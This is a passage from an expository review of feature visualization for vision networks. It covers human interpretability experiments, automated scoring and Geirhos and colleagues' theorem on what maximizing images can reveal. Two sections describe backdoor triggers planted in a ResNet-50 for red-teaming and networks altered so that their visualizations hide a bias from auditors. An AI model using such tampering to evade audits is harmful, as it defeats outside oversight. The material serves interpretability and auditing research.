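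Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the result. Everyone in the first experiment had experience with convolutional networks, and in the second the experts did not do significantly better than the others. But these groups were small, and participants could count as experts with far less than the thousands of hours that Olah's team had spent looking at neurons.

The team also checked whether published pictures give too good an impression because researchers choose the clearest units. The team had picked nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment for being interpretable, mostly from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. People did only slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen channels, and the difference wasn't significant.

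Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and their average rating was neutral. A few found the images exhausting to interpret, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that the participants had chosen correctly, and didn't know how they had done it.

### Covering part of a photograph

Comments on this study led the group to run a second experiment. If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond, people who see them should be able to predict how its activation changes when someone covers part of a photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on 18 channels of InceptionV1.

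The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel, made two copies, and covered about a sixth of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

For example, a channel that responds to dogs' heads might give an activation of 10 for a photograph of a dog on a lawn. Covering the head lowers the activation to 2, while covering some of the lawn lowers it only to 9. The correct choice is the copy with the lawn covered, but someone who thinks the channel detects grass would choose the other one.

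The team recruited 50 crowd workers for each of five conditions, and again two options meant that guessing would give 50%:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% ± 3 |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% ± 4 |
| Nine top dataset examples | 66% to 67% |
| Five dataset examples and four synthetic images | 66% to 67% |
| Dataset examples with everything blurred except the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

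All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and synthetic images had no significant advantage over the others. People did better than chance even without references, probably because many photographs have an obvious subject. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right 63% of the time, as would someone who always chose the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast. The reference images therefore raised accuracy only about four percentage points above what a person could achieve without knowing anything about the channel.

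The paper's two first authors, who had designed the task, did all the trials themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Some trials were hard because the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference between those effects grew. Accuracy also varied a lot between channels. People did well on one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but on most channels they scored close to or just above chance.

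This is evidence against the claim that synthetic images help people understand causes better, but the test is coarse. A square of that size can cover a dog's eyes, ears and muzzle together, so the experiment can't show whether people would distinguish an eye detector from a head detector, the kind of distinction synthetic images should help with most.

The lead that photographs had in the first study also disappeared in this one, possibly because both options were copies of the same photograph. Participants couldn't succeed just by choosing the one that looked more like the references.

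Researchers rarely rely on synthetic images alone, and *Feature Visualization* recommended checking them against photographs. The condition with five photographs and four synthetic images tested a simple version of this practice and showed no benefit. But crowd workers spent only about 4 to 9 seconds on each trial, so the experiment provides little evidence about how useful a synthetic image is as the start of a long investigation, such as the Circuits team's study of curve detectors.

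### Larger and newer networks

Both studies used InceptionV1, which has a reputation for being unusually easy to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks to test whether units are easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. One reason to expect this of larger networks is that they have more units, so fewer features would have to share one.

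The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and two CLIP models on 400 million images. The team chose 84 units at random from each network, and about 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 crowd workers took part.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time whichever network the units came from. The differences between networks were mostly not significant, and neither larger networks nor more training data helped. People did worse on units from ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on units from InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. They did worse with synthetic images than with photographs for all seven networks tested with both. The team didn't test the two vision transformers with synthetic images because there was no generally accepted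 way to make the images for them.

Comparing networks fairly is difficult, because researchers had mostly tuned the 2017 recipe on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted it for each unit:

1. Run at least 2,500 steps, and stop when the gradients no longer get smaller.
2. Check that the resulting images activate the unit more than any photograph does.
3. Add the diversity term, and search for the largest weight at which the images still activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph.

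This made the images comparable in how strongly they activated their units, but not necessarily in how easy they were to read. Using as much of the diversity term as possible may have made some images more confusing, since the term can add irrelevant objects.

Synthetic images gave significantly better results for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the earlier observation that such networks produce less noisy images. But photographs were still much more helpful for this network too.

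### Photographs that activate a unit less strongly

All of these experiments tested people on photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's range. Such photographs make the task as easy as possible, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of how well people understand a unit's usual behavior. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder in tests of two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50. They kept the same reference images but took the photographs people had to judge from less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile.

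At the 99th percentile, where an activation is still higher than 99% of the others, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to understand from extreme photographs were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

The harder task would be unfair if one kind of image produced the strongest activations and another produced the moderate ones, since the references showed only the first kind. The team looked for separate peaks in the activations, which might have indicated this, and found a single smooth distribution. That isn't conclusive, because a polysemantic neuron could respond to cats and cars at overlapping strengths. But people who use a viewer face the same problem, and they will make wrong predictions about the rest of a unit's behavior if the references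 show only part of it.

The result agrees with what Cammarata and colleagues found when they sorted one curve detector's activations by hand. Images that maximize an activation seem to be a poor guide to ordinary activations, at least for someone who sees only those images.

### Replacing the participants with a program

The team estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's units this way with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images look.

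Let E₊ be the strongly activating reference images for a unit and E₋ the weakly activating ones. For a test photograph q, the program calculates

Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

where s is the average similarity between q and a set of references. If q₊ is the photograph that really activates the unit more and q₋ is the other, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ( α · [ Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋) ] )

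The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 0.5. The constant α controls how confident the program's predictions are, and the team set it using 5% of the units that people had already judged.

For example, suppose q₊ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so Δ(q₊) is 0.30. If the similarities for q₋ are 0.35 and 0.45, Δ(q₋) is −0.10. The difference between the two Δ values is 0.40, and with α set to 5 for illustration, p is about 0.88. Averaging p over 20 pairs of photographs gives the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

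The scores closely matched human accuracy in the 2023 experiment, with a correlation of 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for averages over whole networks. Random variation in the human results would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82 for individual units.

Zimmermann and colleagues then used the program to predict results for units that nobody had tested. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 new participants. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring units.

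The team could now compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. InceptionV1 ranked first, so its reputation seems deserved, and the accuracies in the first experiment probably overstate how well people would do with a typical network. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Similarly, the average score of a single ResNet-50 rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that networks first learn simple features, such as colors, and later replace them with more complex ones.

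These comparisons used photographs as references. The team also checked the method on synthetic images and found a correlation of 0.95 with human accuracy, again for averages over networks.

A high score shows that a unit's strongly activating images look alike, but not that the unit detects anything meaningful. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depended heavily on color. The program only compares the pictures and has no other information about the unit. It does well and badly on the same units as people do, so people may also be solving much of the task by matching appearances. Other researchers have since used the approach for different tasks, such as the odd-one-out test in *AutoPsych*.

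### Finding planted flaws

In all of these tests, people had to predict responses to ordinary photographs, for which top dataset examples are a natural guide. Synthetic images should have more of an advantage when a network reacts to something that isn't in the researcher's dataset. Casper, Li and colleagues created such cases in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. Each trojan made the network give a particular wrong label when an image contained a certain trigger.

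They planted the flaws by training the network for two more passes through ImageNet with a small share of the images altered or relabeled. There were four flaws of each type:

| Type of trigger | Example | Wrong label | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin | Ice cream | 82% to 100% |
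| Object in the scene | A fork | Cicada | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one class of image. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan.

The team then tried to reveal each trigger with nine methods for synthesizing or assembling images. Four were versions of feature visualization, made with Lucent. They visualized either the output for the wrong label or ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that strongly influenced it. For each of these two targets, the team optimized either Fourier coefficients or the weights of a pattern generator like the one used to make the fooling images.

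For each method, 100 people looked at the method's ten best images for each flaw and chose the flaw's trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the standard error for each result is at most 5 percentage points.

| Method | How it makes the images | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Reconstructs a trigger, with penalties on its size and strength | Among the lowest |
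| Feature visualization with Fourier coefficients, of the output or of inner neurons | Uses Lucid's standard parameterization | Among the lowest |
| Feature visualization with a pattern generator, of inner neurons | Optimizes the generator's weights | In the middle |
| Adversarial patch | Optimizes a patch that causes the wrong label when pasted into photographs | In the middle |
| Feature visualization with a pattern generator, of the output | Optimizes the generator's weights | Among the highest |
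| Robust feature-level adversaries, in two versions | Makes patches with a generator trained on images | Among the highest |
| SNAFUE | Finds natural images that affect the network in a similar way to synthetic patches | Among the highest |
| All nine together | Shows people every method's images | Highest, but not by a significant margin |

No single method helped people find the triggers more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. With eight options, people would score 50% if they knew the answer in about 43% of cases and guessed in the rest. The same knowledge would give a score of about 71% in a two-choice test.

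For the same output, the standard Fourier version of feature visualization did badly and the pattern generator did well. The choice of parameterization can therefore determine whether people find a flaw, even when the network and the objective stay the same. A researcher who looks at only one kind of synthetic image can't safely conclude that a network has no such flaw.

Visualizing inner neurons was less useful than visualizing the output directly. Casper and colleagues thought the network probably recognizes a trigger through activity across many neurons, and that images of individual neurons add irrelevant details. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find unexpected behavior by browsing a viewer one neuron at a time.

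The researchers also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did. Synthesis compared well with these methods in this setting because it gave people some useful clues without any examples of the trigger.

Twelve flaws and a multiple-choice survey are a narrow basis for ranking methods, and Casper and colleagues caution that the results may depend on the survey's design. Real flaws may also be harder to find, because planting a flaw tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong label. Participants chose from eight options that included the right answer, but someone checking a real network would have no such list and might not know which label to investigate.

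## When the image misleads: evidence and theory, 2023 to 2024

The experiments with people didn't explain why synthetic images were often a poorer guide to a unit than photographs. One possible reason is that the network processes the two differently. If a synthetic image excites the "cat" output by a route that photographs of cats never take, studying the image may reveal little about how the network recognizes cats.

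In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility on an ordinary InceptionV1, then proved a theorem about how much anyone can infer from the images that activate a unit most and least. Some of these researchers had also worked on the experiments with people.

Leavitt and Morcos had warned more generally, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), that a vivid picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. They therefore urged researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. One such hypothesis is that synthetic images show how a network processes photographs, but hardly anyone had tested it inside a network until 2023.

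### Comparing routes through the network

Photographs of cats share features such as paws and whiskers, so they should activate some of the same neurons in the layers before the "cat" output. If a synthetic image optimized for that output shows what the network responds to in photographs, it should activate many of those neurons too.

Geirhos and colleagues checked this layer by layer. In each layer they measured the similarity between the activations for three kinds of pair:

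- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane
- a photograph and a synthetic image for the same class

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all the neurons in the layer by activation for each of two images and measures how well the two rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Suppose four neurons have activations of (5, 1, 3, 0) for one photograph and (9, 2, 4, 1) for another. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. An image that produces (3, 0, 5, 1) has a correlation of 0.6 with the first photograph.

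Raw correlations are hard to compare between layers, because even unrelated photographs have some activations in common. The team therefore rescaled them:

r = (s_synthetic − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Each s is the average correlation for one kind of pair. An r of 1 matches the average similarity of photographs from the same class, and an r of 0 matches that of photographs from different classes. For example, if the average correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.10 between a cat photograph and a photograph of something else, and 0.12 between a cat photograph and a synthetic cat, then r is (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 0.1.

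The team picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each. They left out photographs that the network misclassified, since those are poor examples of what excites the class output. By their count, InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 neurons. Comparing every pair of photographs in the validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so they sampled the pairs.

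Through about the first two thirds of the layers, r stayed near 0. In many of these layers, a photograph of a cat was no more similar to a synthetic cat than to a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third of the network. Two other measures gave the same result.

The rise at the end is weak evidence for the images. The optimizer increased the class score, which the network computes from its last layers, so those layers had to respond somewhat as they do to a real example. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in a late layer can still come from different activations in earlier layers.

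A mismatch in the first few layers matters less, since a synthetic cat can have strange colors and edges and still show the right parts of a cat. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious because *Feature Visualization* had described those layers of InceptionV1 as where patterns and parts of objects appear. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

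### Other explanations for the mismatch

A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images failed simply because they were unlike anything in the training set. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are about 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's categories.

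In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of subject or source therefore doesn't explain the result. The team left open the possibility that synthetic images are far more unusual than anything in NINCO, which seems likely from their appearance. That would explain the mismatch, but it wouldn't make the images a better guide to photographs.

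Layout may account for some of the low correlation. The measure compares neurons one by one, and each neuron corresponds to a particular position in the image. Photographs often have one object near the middle, while a synthetic class image may have pieces of the object scattered across it. The two images could therefore excite the same channels at different positions and have a low correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would show how much layout matters.

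*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check with 50 classes, and ordinary synthetic images did poorly again. The paper also tested a method that starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever excites the chosen unit. A penalty keeps the activations in an early layer close to those of the original photograph. The researchers made 1,751 of these images, one from each correctly classified validation photograph in the 50 classes, and compared each with the photographs in its class other than its source. On average, the exaggerated images resembled those photographs more closely than the photographs resembled each other.

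Without the penalty, the exaggerated images' activations drifted away from those typical of photographs and toward those of ordinary synthetic images. Starting from noise therefore can't be the whole cause of the mismatch, because optimization can also move an image away from typical activations when it starts with them.

An image can pass this check without being a good explanation. An untouched photograph would pass, but it wouldn't show which of its contents the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a grass-detecting unit in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic synthetic picture of a cow on grass would pass, and people would probably mistake the unit for a cow detector.

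### Class outputs and hidden units

Geirhos and colleagues chose class outputs because everyone knows what those units should respond to. Most of the pictures in Microscope and the Circuits articles show hidden units, such as curve detectors, which the check doesn't test directly. Even if a synthetic image for "cat" fails to excite a whisker detector in the middle of the network, an image made for the whisker detector could still be right.

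The check is hard to extend to hidden units because nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit selects for, as *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) points out. There is therefore no labeled set of photographs to compare with, though the unit's top dataset examples could serve as a substitute. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) use patches of such photographs as a reference when they synthesize images for hidden units.

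But these photographs also contain things unrelated to the unit. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a bird's beak. Photographs of beaks often include grass, which activates other neurons in the same layers. A synthetic image of a beak alone would score worse than one that included grass, even though leaving out the grass is supposed to be an advantage of synthesis. Görgün and colleagues handle this by weighting each earlier activation by its estimated relevance to the chosen unit. A check for hidden units could use the same weights, but its result would then also depend on how well the attribution method worked.

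The same problem may affect the check on class outputs. Photographs of a class share some background that the class output hardly uses, and a synthetic image scores lower for omitting it.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different routes may explain why people did worse with synthetic images than with photographs. This is plausible, but the experiments with people tested hidden channels, so nobody can tell from the class results whether synthetic images for the channels that confused people also took unusual routes.

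### What the theorem assumes

Geirhos and colleagues' theorem applies to both hidden units and class outputs. It concerns an ideal version of feature visualization, in which the optimizer always finds the true maximum and minimum.

Let a(x) be a unit's activation for an image x, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every pixel value also lies between 0 and 1. A person who visualizes the unit learns four things:

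Φ(a) = (x_min, x_max, a_min, a_max)

These are the image that activates the unit least, the image that activates it most, and the two activations. The person then uses some rule D to turn this information into a prediction for every other image. The theorem calls this rule a decoder, and it can be anything, including a person's judgment. The prediction's error is the largest difference between the predicted and real activations for any image:

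error = maxₓ | a(x) − D(Φ(a))(x) |

One simple decoder always predicts the halfway value, (a_min + a_max)/2. No activation lies outside the range from a_min to a_max, so the error is at most

(a_max − a_min)/2

This guess doesn't require looking at either image, and the theorem is that looking at them can't guarantee a better one. For every decoder and every unit a, there is another possible unit a′ with exactly the same four pieces of information, for which the decoder's error is at least half the range.

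### Two units with the same pictures

An image with a single pixel is enough to show why. Let x be its brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and consider two units:

p(x) = 0.02x + 1.96 · max(0, x − 0.5)

q(x) = 1.98x − 1.96 · max(0, x − 0.5)

The max(0, …) part is ordinary rectification, so each formula is a very small neural network. Both activations rise steadily with brightness:

| Brightness x | p(x) | q(x) |
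|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.505 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both units, p and q, feature visualization produces a black pixel for minimum activation and a white pixel for maximum activation. But a medium gray pixel barely activates p and almost fully activates q.

A person who has seen only the black and white pixels has to make the same prediction for both units. Their activations for the gray pixel differ by 0.98, so any prediction is off by at least 0.49 for one of them. Predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.49 for both units, while predicting 0.9 is close for q but off by 0.89 for p. The proof in *Don't trust your eyes* uses similar functions that reach exactly 0 and 1 at the middle, which makes the unavoidable error exactly half the range.

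Even an easier question, whether the gray pixel's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum, has no reliable answer. It is nearer the minimum for p and nearer the maximum for q, so the same answer can't be right for both.

In a real network, p and q might differ in selectivity. One unit might respond only to a nearly perfect dog's face, and another to anything slightly like one, yet the same picture could maximally activate both. A tuning curve would distinguish them because it includes their responses to the cases in between.

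### How much extra knowledge helps

The theorem might seem to depend on knowing nothing about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues therefore worked through a list of assumptions, which get roughly stronger toward the bottom of this table:

| What the person knows about the unit | Can they predict activations to a chosen accuracy? | Can they tell which extreme an activation is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
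| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some set of training data as well as possible | No | No |
| A limit L on how fast its activation can change | No | Only if L is small |
| It is linear within each of several regions | No | No |
| Its activation never falls as pixels get brighter, or never rises | No | No |
| It is convex: its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
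| It is a weighted sum of two or more pixel values, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel value, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that the images can't guarantee a correct prediction, though a person may still get particular units right.

The units p and q already cover several rows. Both are neural networks, consist of straight pieces, and rise steadily, so knowing these properties doesn't help tell them apart. Knowing that a network has fitted its training data doesn't help either, because we can construct one dataset for which p is the ideal answer and another for which q is the ideal answer. A researcher who knows the actual training data has more information than this row assumes.

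A limit on how fast the activation can change is more useful. Suppose a one-pixel unit has an activation of 0 for black and 1 for white, and its activation can change by at most 1.2 times the change in brightness. For a gray pixel at 0.5, the activation must be between 0.4 and 0.6, because it can change by at most 0.6 between gray and either black or white. With a limit of 2, any value from 0 to 1 is possible again. For ordinary image classifiers, the limit is probably too high to be useful, since adversarial examples show that tiny changes to a photograph can greatly change their scores.

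Knowing that the function is convex also narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't determine the function. The function a(x) = x is convex, and so is one that stays at 0 up to the middle and then climbs to 1. These two differ by 0.5 at the middle, so the smallest error that can be guaranteed at that point is a quarter of the range.

It may seem odd that a weighted sum of two pixels is on the list of failures, because optimization recovered the weights of the two-pixel unit in the first section. The difference is in the limit on the image. That example fixed the image's total length, so the optimizer had to divide a budget between the pixels, and the solution showed their relative importance. The theorem limits each pixel separately, so the optimizer simply pushes every pixel to one end of its range. Take these two units:

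0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

Both units reach a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0). For the image (1, 1), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The optimized images show the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a regularizer could make such units predictable. The theorem therefore depends partly on the limits placed on the image, at least for very simple units.

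Showing more images doesn't remove the problem, because two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest peaks and still differ near them. The same reasoning applies to top dataset examples, so the theorem is no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

### Worst cases and trained networks

One objection is that the theorem describes the worst case. It shows that a misleading unit can exist for any set of images, but not that training is likely to produce one. Errors also count on any possible image, and most possible images look like static, so a decoder could be right about every photograph ever taken and still fail.

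Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how common such units are. But the functions in their proof are very simple, so there is no obvious reason that training would avoid them, and the proof also works with many variations on them. Estimating how often training produces such functions would require knowing which functions training on real photographs tends to find, which the team left as an open problem.

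The experiments with people provide some evidence that most units are not as misleading as the theorem allows. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, people who saw only synthetic images predicted responses well above chance, including for randomly chosen channels.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that the two results are compatible. A person may interpret one unit's images correctly, but another possible unit would have the same images and behave differently, and the person can't tell from the images which unit they are looking at. This is correct, but it shows only that the images can't guarantee a correct prediction, and they may still help people make a useful guess. The participants also had an easier task than the one in the theorem, because they chose between photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range. The later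 experiment found that synthetic images hardly helped when the photographs were less extreme.

The theorem also suggests that people should find simpler units easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had human scores. For each unit, they ran feature visualization from each of 20 photographs that strongly activated it, and measured how much the direction of the gradient changed between steps. The direction never changes for a plain weighted sum, so small changes suggest that a unit is close to linear.

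People did better on units whose gradients turned less at the very beginning, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score. But the relationship weakened when the team included all 512 steps. A second measure of linearity, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had a correlation of only 0.02. Support for the prediction is therefore weak, and the team called the evidence preliminary.

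### Networks that someone has altered

People who control a network can alter it so that its visualizations show unrelated pictures while barely changing its accuracy. In one of Geirhos and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This matters most for audits, when a regulator or other outsider examines a model that someone else trained. Nguyen and colleagues had suggested in their survey that feature visualization become a standard part of testing AI applications. But a company whose model relies on people's gender to make decisions would have a motive to hide that bias if removing it made the model less accurate. The company could give the auditor a model whose pictures look harmless. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization isn't a reliable auditing tool for anyone who didn't train the model.

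They didn't know whether anyone would really do this. They expected that once people knew about a particular kind of alteration, it would be easy to develop a way to detect it, and that someone would then find a new kind. Attacks and defenses for adversarial examples have followed each other in this way for years.

Looking at photographs as well as synthetic images makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and others, published in 2024, that altered a network's top dataset examples while leaving its synthetic images unchanged. The model's decisions give an auditor more reliable evidence. An altered network still has to perform well on ordinary inputs, so a bias that affects those decisions should show up when the auditor compares its results on carefully chosen test cases.

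Researchers who train their own networks, or download a well-known InceptionV1 from a trusted source, have little reason to worry about tampering. The mismatch in routes and the theorem matter more to them, because both apply even when no one has tampered with the network.

### Exploring and confirming

On the poster for their paper, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. The paper says researchers should always combine feature visualization with other methods, including dataset examples. It also asks anyone who proposes a new visualization method to report how the method does on the paper's check.

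The most careful earlier work already followed much of this advice. Researchers pasted noodles into photographs of frying pans, or showed drawn curves to curve detectors, to test guesses that had come from synthetic images. Neither a mismatch in routes nor the theorem undermines those tests, because the researchers measured the network's responses directly instead of inferring them from a maximum.

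The advice conflicts with the shortcut that Cammarata and colleagues had defended, which was to identify a unit from only a synthetic picture and the photographs that activate it most. Both kinds of image come from the top of the unit's activation range, so their agreement is only weak evidence about how the unit behaves at lower activations.

A researcher who thinks a channel detects wheels could write down predictions before running the network. Drawings of wheels in various sizes and brightnesses should activate the channel, while plates and clocks should activate it much less. Covering the wheels in a photograph of a car should lower the activation more than covering the doors. The researcher should also test photographs chosen at random from the middle of the channel's activation range. If the channel responds to plates as strongly as to wheels, the guess was wrong, even if the synthetic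 image looks like a wheel.

Later papers set similar standards for interpretability research in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for testing methods in average and worst cases as well as the best ones, and for stress tests that can expose convincing but false explanations. *Position* (2026), on studying how models develop during training, argues that an explanation should predict when a model will fail and which changes to the model would alter its behavior.

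## Natural-looking images and learned features, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 feature visualization had two problems. Its synthetic images often looked unlike any photograph, and many of the neurons they depicted responded to several unrelated things. Some researchers used photographs, or models trained on photographs, to keep the images natural. Others stopped visualizing single neurons and instead visualized combinations of neurons that a second network had learned to identify. Both efforts became more urgent as vision transformers spread, because the 2017 recipe often produced little but noise when applied to them.

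### Where to look inside a transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. ViT-B/16, a common version, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with 768 numbers for each, and processes them in 12 blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information between patches, using three lists for each patch called the query, key and value. A feed-forward layer then processes each patch separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 and reducing them back to 768.

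Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that success depended on which of these numbers they visualized. Images for the queries, keys and values were full of high-frequency patterns, and those for early blocks looked much like those for late ones. Images for the 3,072 expanded numbers showed recognizable textures and objects. The team hypothesized that the network packs many concepts into each list of 768 numbers but can keep them separate in the wider layer.

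Their objective for one of these numbers was its total over all patches, much like the objective for a whole channel in a convolutional network. They added a total variation penalty and averaged the result over several copies of the image, each shifted, recolored and overlaid with random noise. They applied the method to 38 models.

As in earlier viewers, they showed each synthetic image beside the photographs that most activated the same unit. One synthetic image from the fifth block looked like gravel. The top photograph for that unit showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit was active on the patches of road but not on the lizard.

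The pictures progressed from textures in early layers to parts and then whole objects in later ones, as in convolutional networks. This is more surprising in a transformer, because attention gives even the first block access to the whole image, so that block could in principle learn complex features. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which labeled neurons with words instead of making pictures, also found colors and patterns in early layers and objects in late ones.

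In the last block, however, a unit for shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image, not just where the cart was. To test whether each patch now carried information about the whole image, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the network's final classification weights to one patch at a time. This gave the right answer 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the network used normally. An activation map from this block is therefore a poor guide to where an object is.

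### Keeping the frequencies of a photograph

Optimizing images for the class outputs of newer networks still produced noisy results. Fel and colleagues used the 2017 recipe to make ten images for each of a transformer's 1,000 classes and found far more high-frequency content than in ImageNet photographs. Images from older networks such as VGG didn't have this excess. The recipe slows the growth of high-frequency patterns but doesn't limit their strength, and in deeper networks that no longer seems to be enough.

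Their method, magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), sets a strict limit. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark stripes fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs and lets the optimizer change only the phases:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[ a( τ( F⁻¹( r·e^{iφ} ) ) ) ]

Here r is the list of average magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and the other symbols are the same as in the 2017 recipe. The only random changes τ are cropping and added noise. There is no penalty to tune, and the optimizer has half as many numbers to adjust.

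Phase alone can change a picture greatly. Suppose a row of pixels contains a coarse wave of strength 1 and a wave three times as fine of strength ⅓. In one alignment, the brightness at five evenly spaced points is 0, 0.94, 0.67, 0.94 and 0, which makes a broad bar with steep sides. If the fine wave shifts by half its wavelength, the values become 0, 0.47, 1.33, 0.47 and 0, which makes a single narrow peak. Experiments on human vision have found that people recognize objects mainly from phase.

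MACO can't leave part of the frequency range empty, so it can't draw plain stripes, and it may have to put detail in places that don't matter to the unit. It also produces a transparency map, partly to deal with this detail. It averages the gradients from all the optimization steps and fades out the areas where they were small.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe and with plain pixel optimization, on class outputs only, and reported clearly better scores for MACO. One score measured how closely an image resembled photographs of its class. They excluded methods with learned priors because such priors would raise this score automatically. The same objection applies to MACO to a lesser degree, since its images have the frequencies of photographs by design. The team also released Lens, a viewer that shows the most important concepts a ResNet-50 uses for each of the 1,000 ImageNet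 classes.

### Matching activations instead of maximizing one

An image can have natural frequencies and still produce unnatural activations in the network. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, therefore changes the image until its activations have nearly the same distribution as those of chosen photographs, rather than maximizing the network's response.

They match the distributions by sorting. In simplified form, the program minimizes

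Σᵢ ( u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎ )²

where u₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest activation of a channel in the synthetic image and v₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest in the reference. Suppose a channel has activations of 1, 2 and 3 at three positions in the synthetic image, and 0, 1 and 5 in the photograph. Both sets average 2, so a method that compared only averages would find nothing to correct. Sorting pairs 3 with 5, 2 with 1, and 1 with 0, which gives an error of 6. The optimizer can reduce it by concentrating the response in one place. Sorting ignores where the activations occur, so the synthetic image doesn't have to copy the photograph's layout.

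The network under study classified VITAL's class images more accurately than MACO's, and CLIP classified them far more accurately than those of all the rival methods. The CLIP result is more informative, because an optimizer can exploit quirks of the network it works on, and CLIP played no part in making the images. In two user studies, people also found VITAL's images easier to interpret. Some of the images still look more like paintings than photographs.

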